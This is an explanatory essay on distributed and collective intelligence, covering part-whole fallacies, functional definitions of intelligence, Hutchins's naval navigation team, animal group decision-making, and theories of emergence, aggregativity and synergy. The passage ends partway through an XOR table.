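# Distributed intelligence: what it means for a system to be intelligent, and what analogies with human groups can show

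## The claim that intelligence can belong to a system

Distributed intelligence is problem-solving in which several parts hold the information and carry out the steps, so that success depends on how the parts connect. The parts may be people, such as a crew working out their ship's position at sea, or they may be insects, robots or computer programs. Philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, biologists and computer scientists use the idea, often under related names such as collective intelligence or swarm intelligence, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Baltzersen, in *Cultural-Historical Perspectives on Collective Intelligence*, mentions a review of the field in which most papers concerned cognitively simple agents, such as insects, robots and simulation algorithms, rather than human groups.

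These uses depend on the claim that a system, meaning a set of parts and the connections among them, can be intelligent in a way that none of its parts is. In everyday speech, people apply the word to individuals, such as a child or a dog. Some writers now extend the claim to artificial intelligence (AI). They use the achievements of human groups to predict what groups of AI programs will be able to do, which raises the further question of how much such comparisons can establish.

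Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only in scattered fragments, and that no single mind holds all of it. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, a study of navigation aboard ships, argued that groups have cognitive properties of their own, which depend on how the groups organise themselves. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, used the statistical methods that psychologists apply to individuals to look for a general ability in groups. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, claimed that intelligence has always grown out of social organisation and that networks of AI agents will continue this pattern. The underlying idea is much older than these works. Shalizi, in *Naval Collective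 Intelligence*, a review of Hutchins's book, notes that Lucretius already recognised the power of human cooperation, and suggests that Enlightenment writers were the first to see that thinking can also be a collective activity.

### Parts, wholes and levels

A system-level property is true of the whole system and need not be true of any part. For example, a crowd on a station platform might have a density of four people per square metre. No person on the platform has a density in that sense, because it measures how closely people are packed together. The parts can also have properties that the whole lacks, as each person has a pulse but the crowd does not.

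A level is the size of thing one chooses to describe. Most things are parts at one level and wholes at another. A juror is part of a jury, which is part of a court, but a juror is also a whole made up of organs and cells. So the question of whether something is intelligent is incomplete until it specifies a level. "The court reached a sensible decision" can be true when "the people in the court are sensible" is false, and vice versa.

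Some properties pass from parts to wholes. The Fallacy Files, an online guide to errors of reasoning, gives visibility as an example, since a thing is visible if all its parts are. Invisibility does not carry over in this way, because every visible object is made of atoms too small to see. The guide borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "expansive" for properties that pass from all the parts to the whole. The fallacy of composition is treating a property as expansive when it is not. The fallacy of division is the same error in the other direction, from the whole to its parts.

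The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses the example of an investigative team to show that what is true of a group's members may not be true of the group, and vice versa. A team made up entirely of excellent researchers may not be an excellent team, because its members may be unable to work together. An excellent team may also include people who are not excellent researchers but do administrative or supporting work that the team could not manage without.

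Excellence in research is similar enough to intelligence that the same lesson applies. Clever people may form a foolish committee, and an efficient tax office is little evidence that its clerks are brilliant. Sceptics can also commit the fallacy of composition, though this is easier to miss. "No single neuron understands anything, so a brain understands nothing" has exactly the same form as the bad argument about the team, but the property it transfers from the parts to the whole is a lack of understanding. A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, and a team of excellent researchers may well be excellent. But facts about the parts, taken one at a time, can't settle whether the whole has the property. Settling that requires looking at how the parts work together.

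### A definition of intelligence that systems could meet

Whether a crew or a market can be intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence, since defining it as something that happens inside a head would exclude both. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most useful definition here, one meant to cover people, dogs and machines alike. It lists ten definitions by psychologists and looks for what they have in common. In nearly all of them, intelligence is a property of an individual dealing with an external environment. They also repeatedly mention success, which implies a goal of some kind. Their emphasis on learning and adaptation implies that the environment must contain situations the individual could not have foreseen. The paper combines these features into a working definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

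An agent, in this sense, is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and acts back on them. Legg and Hutter also express their definition mathematically. They score an agent's performance in each possible environment and add up the scores, giving more weight to simpler environments. Nobody can compute their measure of complexity, so the formula serves as a theoretical standard and people mostly use the verbal definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes their definition among the candidates for a general one, and notes that Legg and Hutter had reviewed more than 70 others.

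The definition is functional, meaning that it depends on what a thing does, whatever the thing is made of. Anything that keeps time is a clock, for example, whether it uses springs or quartz. Legg and Hutter regard reasoning, planning and learning from experience as capacities that produce intelligence. Something that reached the same results through other capacities, including ones that humans lack, would also count as intelligent. The definition can therefore apply to systems such as firms. A firm has no brain, but it takes in information, acts on it, and reaches or misses its targets.

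For the same reason, a system need not be conscious to count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and hold that consciousness, emotion and free will matter for their purpose only to the extent that they measurably affect performance. They add that they do not deny that these things exist.

Two thought experiments challenge this position. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for human in typed conversation by looking up every reply in an unimaginably large table. Legg and Hutter accept the consequence of their view, saying they would not care how such a machine worked if it could really cope with a huge range of problems. The philosopher John Searle described a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, though he knows no Chinese. To people outside, the room appears to understand the language. Legg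 and Hutter answer that whether the man understands is of no practical concern "so long as the system as a whole" has the required abilities. The dispute is partly about levels, since Searle focuses on one part of the system while Legg and Hutter assess the whole.

These replies are rather hasty as theories of what understanding is, but they serve better as a rule of method. With a functional definition, researchers can test a group without first settling whether it has experiences. However, a good test result does not help answer that question.

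The definition has another problem, which affects systems in particular. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), a philosophical critique, objects that the definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary and a pre-existing goal. These assumptions cause little trouble for a dog, but both are hard to apply to a jury. It is unclear whether the judge's instructions are part of the jury or part of its environment, and whether the goal is a true verdict, a lawful one, or one that all twelve jurors can accept. Similarly, a student scores higher in arithmetic with a calculator than without one, and the examiner decides whether the student-plus-calculator counts as "the agent". The paper proposes that the process by which boundaries and goals form is a more basic kind of intelligence, but it concedes that nobody can ever speak of this kind clearly, which makes it a poor replacement for a working definition.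 The objection still holds, though. Anyone who calls a system intelligent in the functional sense needs to say where the system ends and what counts as success for it, because different choices may lead to different judgments of its intelligence.

General intelligence also requires breadth, which a chess program lacks because it can achieve its goal in only one narrow environment. In psychology the term goes back to Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others. According to Woolley and colleagues, a single statistical factor generally accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores over a diverse set of such tasks. Because that finding is about how people differ from one another, it can't be established by testing a single person or a single machine. Computer scientists use the term more loosely. The survey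 *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as AI that goes beyond narrow domains and can generalise to unfamiliar situations.

The same distinction applies to groups. Baltzersen, following the management scholar Thomas Malone, separates a group's effectiveness at specific goals in a given environment from general collective intelligence, which is the ability to perform well on a wide range of tasks and adapt to new environments. A jury with a good record in fraud trials has shown the narrower ability, but that record is not evidence that the same twelve people could design a bridge or run a shop.

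### Language models, AI agents and multi-agent systems

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions or write code. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a search engine. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents, relies on a model of agency by Bommarito and colleagues. In that model, a minimally agentic system must have a goal, perceive its surroundings and be able to affect them, while a fully agentic system must also work in repeated cycles and adapt its behaviour.

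A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or share an environment. The agents can be copies of the same program. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that handles a complex task by starting new copies of itself, giving each copy a subtask and combining the results.

"AI agent" is a much narrower term than Legg and Hutter's "agent", which covers dogs and perhaps firms. The language model is part of the AI agent, which is part of the multi-agent system, so the warnings about composition and division apply at both levels. A strong model may be part of a badly built agent, and capable agents may interfere with each other.

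### Four claims in one phrase

Loose usage has a cost of its own. Baltzersen cites a complaint by Aulinger and Miller that some definitions of collective intelligence would admit almost any collective action, at which point the concept may end up meaning nothing. A good deal of the looseness comes from running together four claims:

- The parts divide the work among themselves.
- The whole has a property that no part has.
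- The whole outperforms its parts.
- The whole is itself a thinker.

Describing who does what is enough to establish that the parts of a system divide the work. The whole almost always has some trivial property of its own, such as the density of a crowd, so that claim becomes interesting only when someone names the property and shows that it bears on solving problems. Showing that the whole outperforms its members requires measurement, and the result depends on what is measured and whether the comparison is with the average member, the best member, or all the members working separately. Calling the whole a thinker attributes beliefs, aims or understanding to it. A functional test does not assess these, so no score alone can settle the claim.

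Suppose the jurors in a long fraud trial have twelve boxes of documents to read. Each juror reads one box and writes a one-page summary. The forewoman reads all twelve summaries and reaches a verdict, and the others go along with it. The jurors have divided the work, but only the forewoman has the ability to weigh the whole case. The jury has features that she lacks, such as twelve members and the legal power to convict, but none of them helps it find the truth. It hasn't outperformed its members in accuracy either, since one summary may have left out an important invoice that a juror who read all twelve boxes alone might have caught. The jury is much faster than a single juror, however, so a claim about outperformance has to state the measure. There is also no sign of a thinker besides the jurors, because the only judgement on the whole case was the forewoman's.

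In other arrangements, some of the remaining claims hold and others don't. If all twelve jurors read everything, argue for a week and split six against six, the jury is deadlocked. Deadlock is a system-level property, because each juror still has a firm opinion, and it leaves the jury worse at reaching a verdict than any one of its members.

The jurors could instead skip the discussion and hand twelve secret ballots to a clerk, who announces the majority. Over many trials, and under the right conditions, the majority could be correct more often than a typical juror. Calling the jury a thinker because of this would require a reason to credit it with a judgement beyond the twelve votes and the clerk's arithmetic. Shalizi adds the same caution to the Enlightenment idea that social groups conduct and amplify thinking, "which is not to say that societies have thoughts".

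## What makes an intelligence distributed

A definition of distributed intelligence has to describe how a system's parts work together as well as the parts themselves, because the same parts can be arranged differently. It needs to cover which part holds which information, what passes between the parts, how their contributions combine, and how the system corrects errors. For example, the same twelve jurors with the same evidence could argue for a week or hand secret ballots to a clerk without discussion. If they argue, they hear each other's reasons, and one juror can correct another who has misremembered an invoice. In a secret ballot, nobody catches that mistake, and the clerk counts the juror's vote with the rest.

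Problem-solving is distributed to the extent that its success depends on the system's organisation, including how its parts are connected. A simple check is to keep the parts, change the connections and see whether performance changes. Adding connections need not improve performance. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins simulated communities of connectionist networks, which are programs built from many simple linked units, to explore how patterns of communication affect what a group can work out, and reached what he calls the surprising conclusion that more communication is not always better.

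### How a navigation team fixes its position

On a large navy ship, one person does the navigation for most of a voyage. When the ship enters or leaves port and has little room to manoeuvre, the work may be more than any one person can do, so a team takes over. Seifert and Hutchins observed both arrangements aboard several ships for *Learning from Error*. The comparison is useful because the problem stays much the same while the organisation changes.

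Hutchins's main example is a helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, passing through San Diego harbour. In *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of his book, Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe how a team of up to ten people works out the ship's position in a cycle they usually repeat every three minutes.

The basic measurement is a bearing, the direction from the ship to a landmark in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse has a bearing of 045, which is north-east, the ship lies south-west of it, somewhere along a line that can be drawn on the chart. A bearing on a second landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross.

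At an agreed moment, two observers on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks the team has already chosen. Each observer looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale. One lines up a lighthouse, reads 045 and reports it over the intercom. On the bridge, a recorder writes the number in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets the angle on a protractor-like tool and draws the line on the chart. The lines from the three landmarks form a small triangle, and the plotter assumes the ship is inside it. Meanwhile, another crew member measures the water's depth, and from time to time the team compares the visual fix with radar, satellite and other readings. The navigator and an assistant supervise the work, interpret the chart and log, and give orders to the helmsman.

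By the end of the cycle, one piece of information has been a view through a sight, a number on a scale, a spoken report, a log entry, an angle on an instrument and a line on paper. Hutchins calls this kind of computation the propagation of representational state across media. A representation is anything that stands for something else, as the line stands for the ship's possible positions. He can use the same terms for steps inside someone's head and steps on the chart table, so he can follow the calculation from one to the other.

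No member of the team performs the whole calculation. An observer can do his job without knowing where the ship is, since the bearing may be only three digits to him. The plotter has to turn those digits back into a direction, but hears them from the recorder and doesn't see the lighthouse. According to Keller and Bazerman, no one is aware of everything going on at any moment, and even the navigator works mainly from the chart and log. The steps a lone navigator would follow depend on one another, so team members who divide those steps also depend on one another. For example, the plotter cannot draw a line until someone has reported a bearing.

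The sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, concludes that it makes no sense for any sailor on the team to say "I compute". He makes the same claim about scientists and their laboratories. This goes too far as a general claim about thinking, because on the open sea one sailor does carry out all the steps, though he relies on charts and instruments that other people made. Latour's claim about the team holds, but it leaves open whether the crew itself thinks.

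How the team handles errors shows most clearly what its organisation contributes. Seifert and Hutchins saw surprisingly high rates of error, but nobody would have suspected this from the final positions alone, because the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the mistakes themselves. The researchers give no counts, so this is their judgement from close observation, notes and recordings.

The plotting procedure catches some of these errors. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team always uses three. Suppose the observer reads 045 but reports 054. If the lighthouse is three nautical miles away, the plotter's line will miss the ship by about 870 metres. Two lines would still cross at a point, so nothing on the chart would look wrong. Three lines would form a visibly larger triangle than usual. The same people with the same skills could miss the mistake if they plotted only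 two lines.

The team relies on its members' knowledge of one another's jobs to work out which bearing is wrong and why, because the triangle does not show this. Sailors start with simple tasks such as taking bearings and later move on to plotting, so the person who receives a faulty bearing has usually taken bearings before.

Seifert and Hutchins describe a different kind of mistake. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour, a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He marked off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor saw that the ship would reach the marked point far too late to return in time. The novice should have taken the four hours, subtracted the time needed to reach the harbour from the ship's present position, and halved the rest. If the harbour was an hour away, the ship could go west for another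 hour and a half, turn at 1330 and take two and a half hours to return. The sailor could spot the mistake because the novice did the calculation on a chart they could both see.

Spreading the work out also causes errors. Observers who treat bearings only as digits often miss readings that they would recognise as absurd if they thought about direction. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving observers a full compass display to remind them of direction, but warn that an observer who expects a particular reading may misread the scale to match. Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who checks the work but takes no part in it. The evaluator can view the result separately, but the team loses a skilled worker, and the evaluator may notice a mistake later than someone doing the calculation would.

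### The same organisation in different materials

This account of the team is structural. It describes roles and connections without specifying who or what fills them. A camera could take the bearings, and a computer could draw the lines. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, the idea that people, insects or machines can all have the same organisation. This makes it possible to compare such different systems.

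How much two systems share depends on how abstractly one describes them. Hutchins uses a scheme by the vision scientist David Marr, which distinguishes what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical means by which it does so. In *Cognition in the Wild* he argues that a single description of what the system computes fits every known technical form of human navigation, including that of the traditional navigators of Micronesia, who use no charts and watch islands against the movement of the sun and stars. They and the *Palau*'s crew solve the same problem with different representations and physical means, which makes them much less alike than two systems with the same organisation.

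Some comparisons reveal a shared mechanism. Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, discuss two mechanisms that they apply both within and across people. In lateral inhibition, the options suppress one another until the most attractive one wins. In a diffusion process, each noisy piece of evidence raises or lowers a running total, and the decision comes when the total reaches a set limit. Raising the limit makes decisions slower but more accurate, whether the evidence comes from one person's successive glances or from several people's reports. Theiner, in *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, notes that the same mathematical models can describe how ants and honeybees choose a new home and how the primate visual cortex detects motion.

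A structural description leaves a good deal out. Hutchins says that people on the bridge cannot be described entirely in computational terms, because rank and social ties affect who talks to whom and how. The team also depends on everyone doing an assigned job regardless of mood. Keller and Bazerman point out that military discipline can't fully explain this, because commercial ships and yachts use similar teams. The reliability of the parts matters too. If two crews have identical roles and procedures but one has not slept for two days, that crew's position fixes will probably be worse. We also can't learn from a description of the organisation what, if anything, it is like to be one of the parts.

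### Three varieties of socially distributed cognition

Groups of animals and people can divide mental work in different ways. Theiner separates the thinking that individuals do on the task itself from the thinking needed to coordinate them, and describes three cases. He uses these cases to question a conjecture, which he attributes to Ken Cheng, that members of larger groups can manage with smaller brains because they share the mental work.

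The conjecture fits golden shiners well. These small fish prefer shaded water, but a fish on its own does only slightly better than chance at staying in it. It can sense how bright the water is where it swims, but can't tell in which direction the water gets darker. It swims more slowly in the dark and tends strongly to stay close to other fish. When a few members of a shoal enter a dark patch and slow down, the rest turn towards them, and the whole shoal soon gathers in the shade. Larger shoals do this more accurately. Each fish needs only simple abilities, because the comparison between light and dark places comes from the group's movements.

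Honeybees looking for a new nest site need more from each individual. The colony sends out several hundred scouts. A scout that finds a promising site returns and performs a waggle dance. The direction of the dance shows where the site is, and its length shows how good the site is. Other scouts are then more likely to visit that site, but they inspect it before joining the dance. Once support for a site passes a threshold, the colony moves there.

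Theiner draws on work by List and Vermeule to explain why the method succeeds. The scouts need to follow one another's dances when deciding which sites to consider, or agreement might take too long. But they also need to judge each site independently, because if they copied one another's judgements, an early mistake could spread through the colony. Independent inspection also lets individual errors cancel out, but only if each bee's judgement is somewhat related to the site's real quality. Each bee therefore needs some minimum ability, so it is unclear whether Cheng's conjecture holds for bees.

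Human collaboration requires even more, at least in the form that the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls joint intentionality. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, but they need each other to catch a stag. To do so, each has to understand that they share a goal, that they have different roles which they could in principle exchange, and that each expects the other to do their part. Contrary to the conjecture, this kind of shared work requires more complex minds. Tomasello's claim that only humans can do this is controversial, and Theiner takes no position on it.

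The *Palau*'s crew shares a feature with each of the three cases, since its observers do simple local tasks, it combines independent readings, and its members understand one another's jobs. If we know only that a system is distributed, we therefore know little about how capable its parts are.

### Neighbouring ideas and doubtful cases

The average of a crowd's guesses is the simplest case that might count as distributed intelligence. The information is spread over many people, and the result can depend on whether they hear one another's guesses first. But each person supplies a finished answer, and no one builds on anyone else's work. This is aggregation, in which a fixed rule combines separate contributions, rather than interaction, in which what one part does changes what another part does. Aggregation shouldn't be excluded altogether, because the honeybees succeed largely by pooling their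 estimates. An average is better treated as a borderline case, with little organisation beyond the rule that combines the guesses.

The philosopher Bryce Huebner sets a stricter standard for when a group has a mind. *Macrocognition*, Tollefsen's review of Huebner's book of that name, explains that he won't credit a group with a mind when it merely combines attitudes its members already have, as he thinks happens when traders set a market price. He also won't when simple rules for individuals explain what the group does, as with termites building a nest. A system can solve problems in a distributed way without meeting this standard.

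Swarm behaviour is a pattern that arises when many individuals respond to others nearby. It counts as distributed intelligence only if it helps to solve a problem. Golden shiners meet that condition because a school of them reaches shade more reliably than any one fish could alone.

A stampede is harder to judge. If a herd of cattle runs from a predator that only three of them have seen, the spreading alarm may save animals that never saw the danger, which is a crude form of distributed problem-solving. People who rush for an exit and block it interact just as intensely, but they defeat their shared aim of getting out. Interaction alone is therefore not enough to make a group intelligent, and whether a particular stampede qualifies depends on what counts as success.

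In extended cognition, a single thinker uses something outside the body as part of its thinking, as when an observer uses an alidade. In people, this is usually easy to distinguish from distributed cognition, which involves several thinkers. Theiner shows that the line is much less clear in other species. Weaver ants glue leaves together with silk from larvae, which they hold and tap on the head. Under Kaplan's "mutual manipulability" criterion, a proposed test for extended cognition, each side's behaviour must affect the other's. The ant and the larva meet this criterion, but two partners working together would too, so it doesn't separate extended from distributed cognition.

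Termites present a similar puzzle. They grow a fungus in their nests, and it breaks down wood into food for them. The fungus could count as the termites' digestive tool, but one could equally say that it keeps termites to maintain its home. Theiner leaves open whether the distinction is more than a human intuition. Both terms apply to the ship, at least, because the observer and the alidade form a small extended system within a distributed one.

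A library also raises the question of where a system ends. Its books hold far more information than any reader could remember, and its catalogue connects them to subjects, but readers and librarians have to find the relevant books and work out answers from them. The library on its own is therefore a store of information, though it can form a distributed system together with the people using it.

Many of these cases involve division of labour, but that is not sufficient either. On a traditional assembly line, each worker performs one step and passes on a half-finished car. If an engineer has worked out every step in advance, the workers are carrying out a solution rather than finding one. None of them could build cars alone at that speed, and rearranging the line would ruin the result, but the engineer did most of the problem-solving. Huebner's related rule for group minds excludes organisations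 that serve only the aims of a few powerful people. The line would become more like the ship's team if workers who noticed badly fitting doors could trace the fault to an earlier step and change how that step was done. A factory may both follow a fixed plan and make such changes, in which case only some of its work is distributed problem-solving.

### If all intelligences are collectives

A single brain fits the definition. None of its billions of neurons can recognise a face or plan a journey, and its abilities depend on how they connect. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, call brains the archetypal example of an intelligent collective and claim that "all intelligences are collectives". On their view, there is no clear contrast between an intelligent individual and an intelligent group. Bodies consist of cells whose ancestors once lived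 alone, and those cells contain structures that descend from bacteria.

They also argue that cells can solve problems together without any neurons. In a newt's kidney, about eight cells normally communicate to form a tube of a certain width. When researchers made the cells much larger, fewer of them joined to form a tube of the same width, and when the cells were largest, a single cell bent round on itself to form the tube. Watson and Levin follow the psychologist William James in treating the ability to reach the same end by different means as a sign of intelligence. Many readers will find that a generous use of the word, and on the functional definition, making one kind of tube is a very narrow achievement.

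The thesis that every intelligence is a collective doesn't imply that every collective is intelligent. A heap of sand, for example, has many parts but solves no problems. Watson and Levin say that connection is necessary but not sufficient, and much of their paper is about which kinds of connection matter.

At any given level, the term still distinguishes some systems from others. A lone navigator on the open sea is a distributed system of neurons, but the work is not distributed among people. In harbour, several people share the work, so the team can lose a bearing over a bad intercom line or catch a mistake that one tired person would have missed.

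The thesis is less certain than its wording suggests. Watson and Levin describe their framework as speculative, and its main support comes from brains, artificial neural networks and living tissue. Ned Block's lookup-table machine is a possible counterexample, because it could meet the functional definition of intelligence even though the entries in its table don't affect one another. Nobody could build such a table, so the thesis may still be true of every intelligence that exists, even if it isn't part of what "intelligence" means.

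Watson and Levin more usefully ask what a particular pattern of connections allows a system to do. Suppose two lookouts have to watch both sides of a ship. They succeed only if they choose different sides, so the right choice for each depends on what the other does. This is a standard case of synergy, in which parts together carry information that none carries alone.

The simplest kind of artificial neural network, a single-layer perceptron, cannot represent this pattern. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total is above a threshold. Let *x* be 1 if the first lookout watches port and 0 if he watches starboard, and let *y* be the same for the second. The network should respond when exactly one of them is 1. With weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t*, this sets four conditions:

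- For the pair (1, 0), it must respond, so *a* > *t*.
- For (0, 1), it must respond, so *b* > *t*.
- For (0, 0), it must stay silent, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- For (1, 1), it must stay silent, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The first two conditions give *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work. A network with an intermediate layer can represent the pattern, because units in that layer can respond to combinations of inputs.

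Watson and Levin conclude that a collective needs some depth in its interactions to take advantage of situations like this. On the ship, an officer who assigns the two sides could provide that depth. Loops in the connections let a system hold a state after the signal that caused it has gone, which is useful for memory, but they can also make the system slow to respond when circumstances change. Layers of control can reduce that problem, because a small change at a higher level can shift many parts at once, as when an officer's single order sends both lookouts to new positions.

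## What emergence means, and why it is not yet intelligence

An emergent property belongs to a whole and depends on how the parts are organised as well as on which parts there are. When two lookouts have to watch both sides of a ship, for example, their success is an emergent property of the pair, because it depends on where each man stands relative to the other. Snowflakes and traffic jams are also emergent, and they are neither intelligent nor especially mysterious, though people who write about groups or AI sometimes use "emergent" as if it meant "intelligent" or "beyond explanation".

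### Weak and strong emergence

A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, even if the only way to discover it is to run the system and watch. It is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it from the parts and their interactions even in principle.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a standard example of weak emergence. It consists of a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell turns off or stays off. Under this rule some small patterns travel across the grid intact, although the rule contains nothing about travel. To learn what happens when two of them collide, one generally has to apply the rule step by step, but this requires only the rule and the starting grid. Rosas,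 Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, trace a popular definition of weak emergence to the philosopher Mark Bedau, who reserves the term for properties derivable only by such exhaustive simulation.

Strong emergence is the much bolder idea that the parts completely fix a property, but the property has effects that the parts and their interactions do not fully account for. Rosas and colleagues note that much of the scientific literature regards this combination as impossible or ill-defined. Defenders of strong emergence usually have consciousness in mind, because they doubt that any amount of knowledge about neurons would let someone deduce what pain feels like.

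Claims about what groups can do need only weak emergence. Hutchins explained the reliability of the *Palau*'s crew by following bearings from one person and instrument to the next, which he could not have done if that reliability were strongly emergent. The crew may not even meet Bedau's stricter definition, since a page of description explains how it fixes a position without simulating ten sailors. Measuring whether a group outperforms its members doesn't depend on the metaphysics. Even the claim that a group literally thinks probably doesn't need strong emergence, since a person's thinking may well follow from neurons and their connections, and it would be odd to demand more of a group.

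### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

According to *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 1997), most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts of a system fit together, whether or not anyone can explain it. *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) gives the example of an electronic oscillator. An inductor, a capacitor and a resistor, properly wired to a voltage source, make a circuit that oscillates, although none of these components oscillates alone. Engineers can calculate the frequency from the properties of the components, so the oscillation is emergent in this undemanding sense even though it is fully explained.

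Organisation can matter in so many ways that Wimsatt works backwards, by stating when it doesn't matter. A property of a whole is a mere aggregate if it meets four conditions:

- It stays the same when parts change places or when equivalent parts replace them.
- Adding or removing parts changes at most its amount.
- It stays the same when someone splits the whole into subgroups and puts them back together.
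- The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

A property that fails any of these is emergent to some extent, and the particular failure shows something about how the organisation matters.

The mass of a pile of stones meets all four. If a thousand stones weigh a kilogram each, the pile weighs 1,000 kilograms whichever stones are at the bottom. Without one stone, it weighs 999 kilograms. A builder who moves the pile in ten barrowloads can weigh each load and add up the results to get the total. The stones also don't affect each other's weight.

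The stability of the same pile, by contrast, depends on how the stones are arranged, because they hold one another up. Swapping two stones that differ, such as a flat one at the bottom and a round one at the top, may bring the pile down, and so may removing a single stone. Tipping the ten barrowloads back into place is unlikely to restore the pile.

A crew's ability to fix its position is much more like the stability of the pile than like its mass. Two equally trained observers can change places without much effect, but a novice observer who changes places with the plotter may not know how to draw the lines. If the plotter leaves and no one takes over, the crew loses the ability entirely, not just in proportion to its size. Splitting the crew in two can be just as damaging. If the observers are in one half and the plotter is in the other, with no intercom between them, the plotter has no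 bearings to draw on the chart. The members also help one another all the time, since the plotter needs the observers' bearings. The ability therefore fails all four conditions.

The result depends on what one counts as a part. Suppose ten ships each have a full navigation team of ten sailors, and the teams never communicate. The total number of fixes they produce in an hour is close to a mere aggregate if the parts are the teams, but far from one if the parts are the hundred sailors. Wimsatt thinks a property usually meets the conditions under some divisions into parts and fails them under others.

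A property can also look like an aggregate because nobody has tried the arrangements that would show otherwise. If three amplifiers multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, a chain of them multiplies it by 30 in any order. (Aggregates needn't involve addition.) But Wimsatt points out that this holds only if the amplifiers form a single chain and each multiplies weak and strong signals by exactly the same amount, which no real amplifier does. Similarly, the average of a crowd's guesses is an aggregate, but the seating may affect it once people hear their neighbours' guesses.

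Full aggregates are rare. In Wimsatt's table of examples, mass is the only real property that qualifies without reservation. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less room after the salt dissolves than they did separately. Majority voting also fails. Suppose nine jurors vote five to four to acquit. If the same jurors sit in three panels of three, and two of the panels each contain two guilty votes, those two panels convict and outvote the third. Regrouping the jurors reverses the verdict without changing anyone's vote. A secret ballot with a majority rule is therefore emergent to some extent, though it involves no discussion and very little organisation.

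This standard is easy to meet, so saying that a group has emergent properties usually tells us very little. Wimsatt finds the different ways of failing the conditions much more interesting than the label "emergent".

### Does the group do anything of its own?

Theiner and some other philosophers have based part of the case for group cognition on Wimsatt's conditions. Palermos (2020), in *Epistemic Collaborations*, also defends group cognition, but on different grounds. He objects that the conditions are compatible with reduction, as Wimsatt admits. A critic can agree that the crew's ability fails all four and still maintain that the sailors, their instruments and their exchanges cause everything the crew appears to cause. "The crew" would then be a convenient label for something with no effects of its own, which philosophers call epiphenomenal.

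His alternative comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, in which a property is a regularity in a system's behaviour. When two systems act on each other continuously, so that the effects of each feed back to it, they show regularities that neither shows alone and that don't appear when their separate behaviours are added together. Palermos argues that every property has to belong to something, so we have to recognise a single coupled system that includes both and has these new regularities.

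He takes an example from the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, who described a married couple, Rudy and Lulu. A visitor asks where they got the stuffed goose on the mantelpiece. Rudy remembers that they were in British Columbia and calls to Lulu for the name of the place. She says it was near one of two towns on a certain lake. He adds that the area had all the fruit stands, and she then remembers the name, Peachland. Each remark prompts the next, and perhaps neither could have remembered the name alone.

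Information that flows mostly in one direction, as in Palermos's examples of testimony in court and hearing something from a stranger, does not create a coupled system in this sense. Simply adding up individual contributions does not create one either. Five people reliably weigh more than one, but their individual weights explain the total without any further system.

This standard is more selective than Wimsatt's, and it focuses on feedback, which researchers can look for. Feedback also mattered to the biologist Richard Levins, whose classification of systems was the starting point for Wimsatt's article. Levins observed that the parts of an engineer's circuit don't alter how other parts respond, so one can study each part separately. In systems whose parts have evolved together, it may be hard even to identify the parts. Human teams fall between these extremes. A navy can specify the plotter's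 job on paper, but sailors also learn from and adjust to the people around them.

On the *Palau*, most of the information in a single cycle flows from the observers to the chart. Over several cycles, the chart also affects what the observers read, because the navigator uses it to order a turn, the ship moves, and the bearings change. Whether this feedback is continuous enough to meet Palermos's standard is a matter of judgement.

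His argument is weakest where it infers a new owner from new regularities. The critic can accept that Rudy and Lulu remember better together and still attribute the regularity to two people who behave differently when they talk. Calling the couple a single system may be useful, but the critic will ask what it adds to a full description of both people and their conversation. Dynamical systems theory can describe the feedback between them in detail without answering that question.

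### Synergy and its measurement

Information theory offers a more exact way to say that a whole has something its parts lack. Its unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. If *H*(*T*) stands for the uncertainty about *T*, and *H*(*T* | *A*) for the uncertainty that remains once *A* is known, then

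*I*(*A*; *T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *A*).

In bits, it is easy to calculate the synergy in a problem like the lookouts', meaning the information that only the two parts together carry. Take two fair coins, *A* and *B*, each showing 0 or 1. The target *T* is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, an operation that computer scientists call exclusive or, or XOR:

| *A* | *B* | *T* = *A* XOR *B* |
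|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
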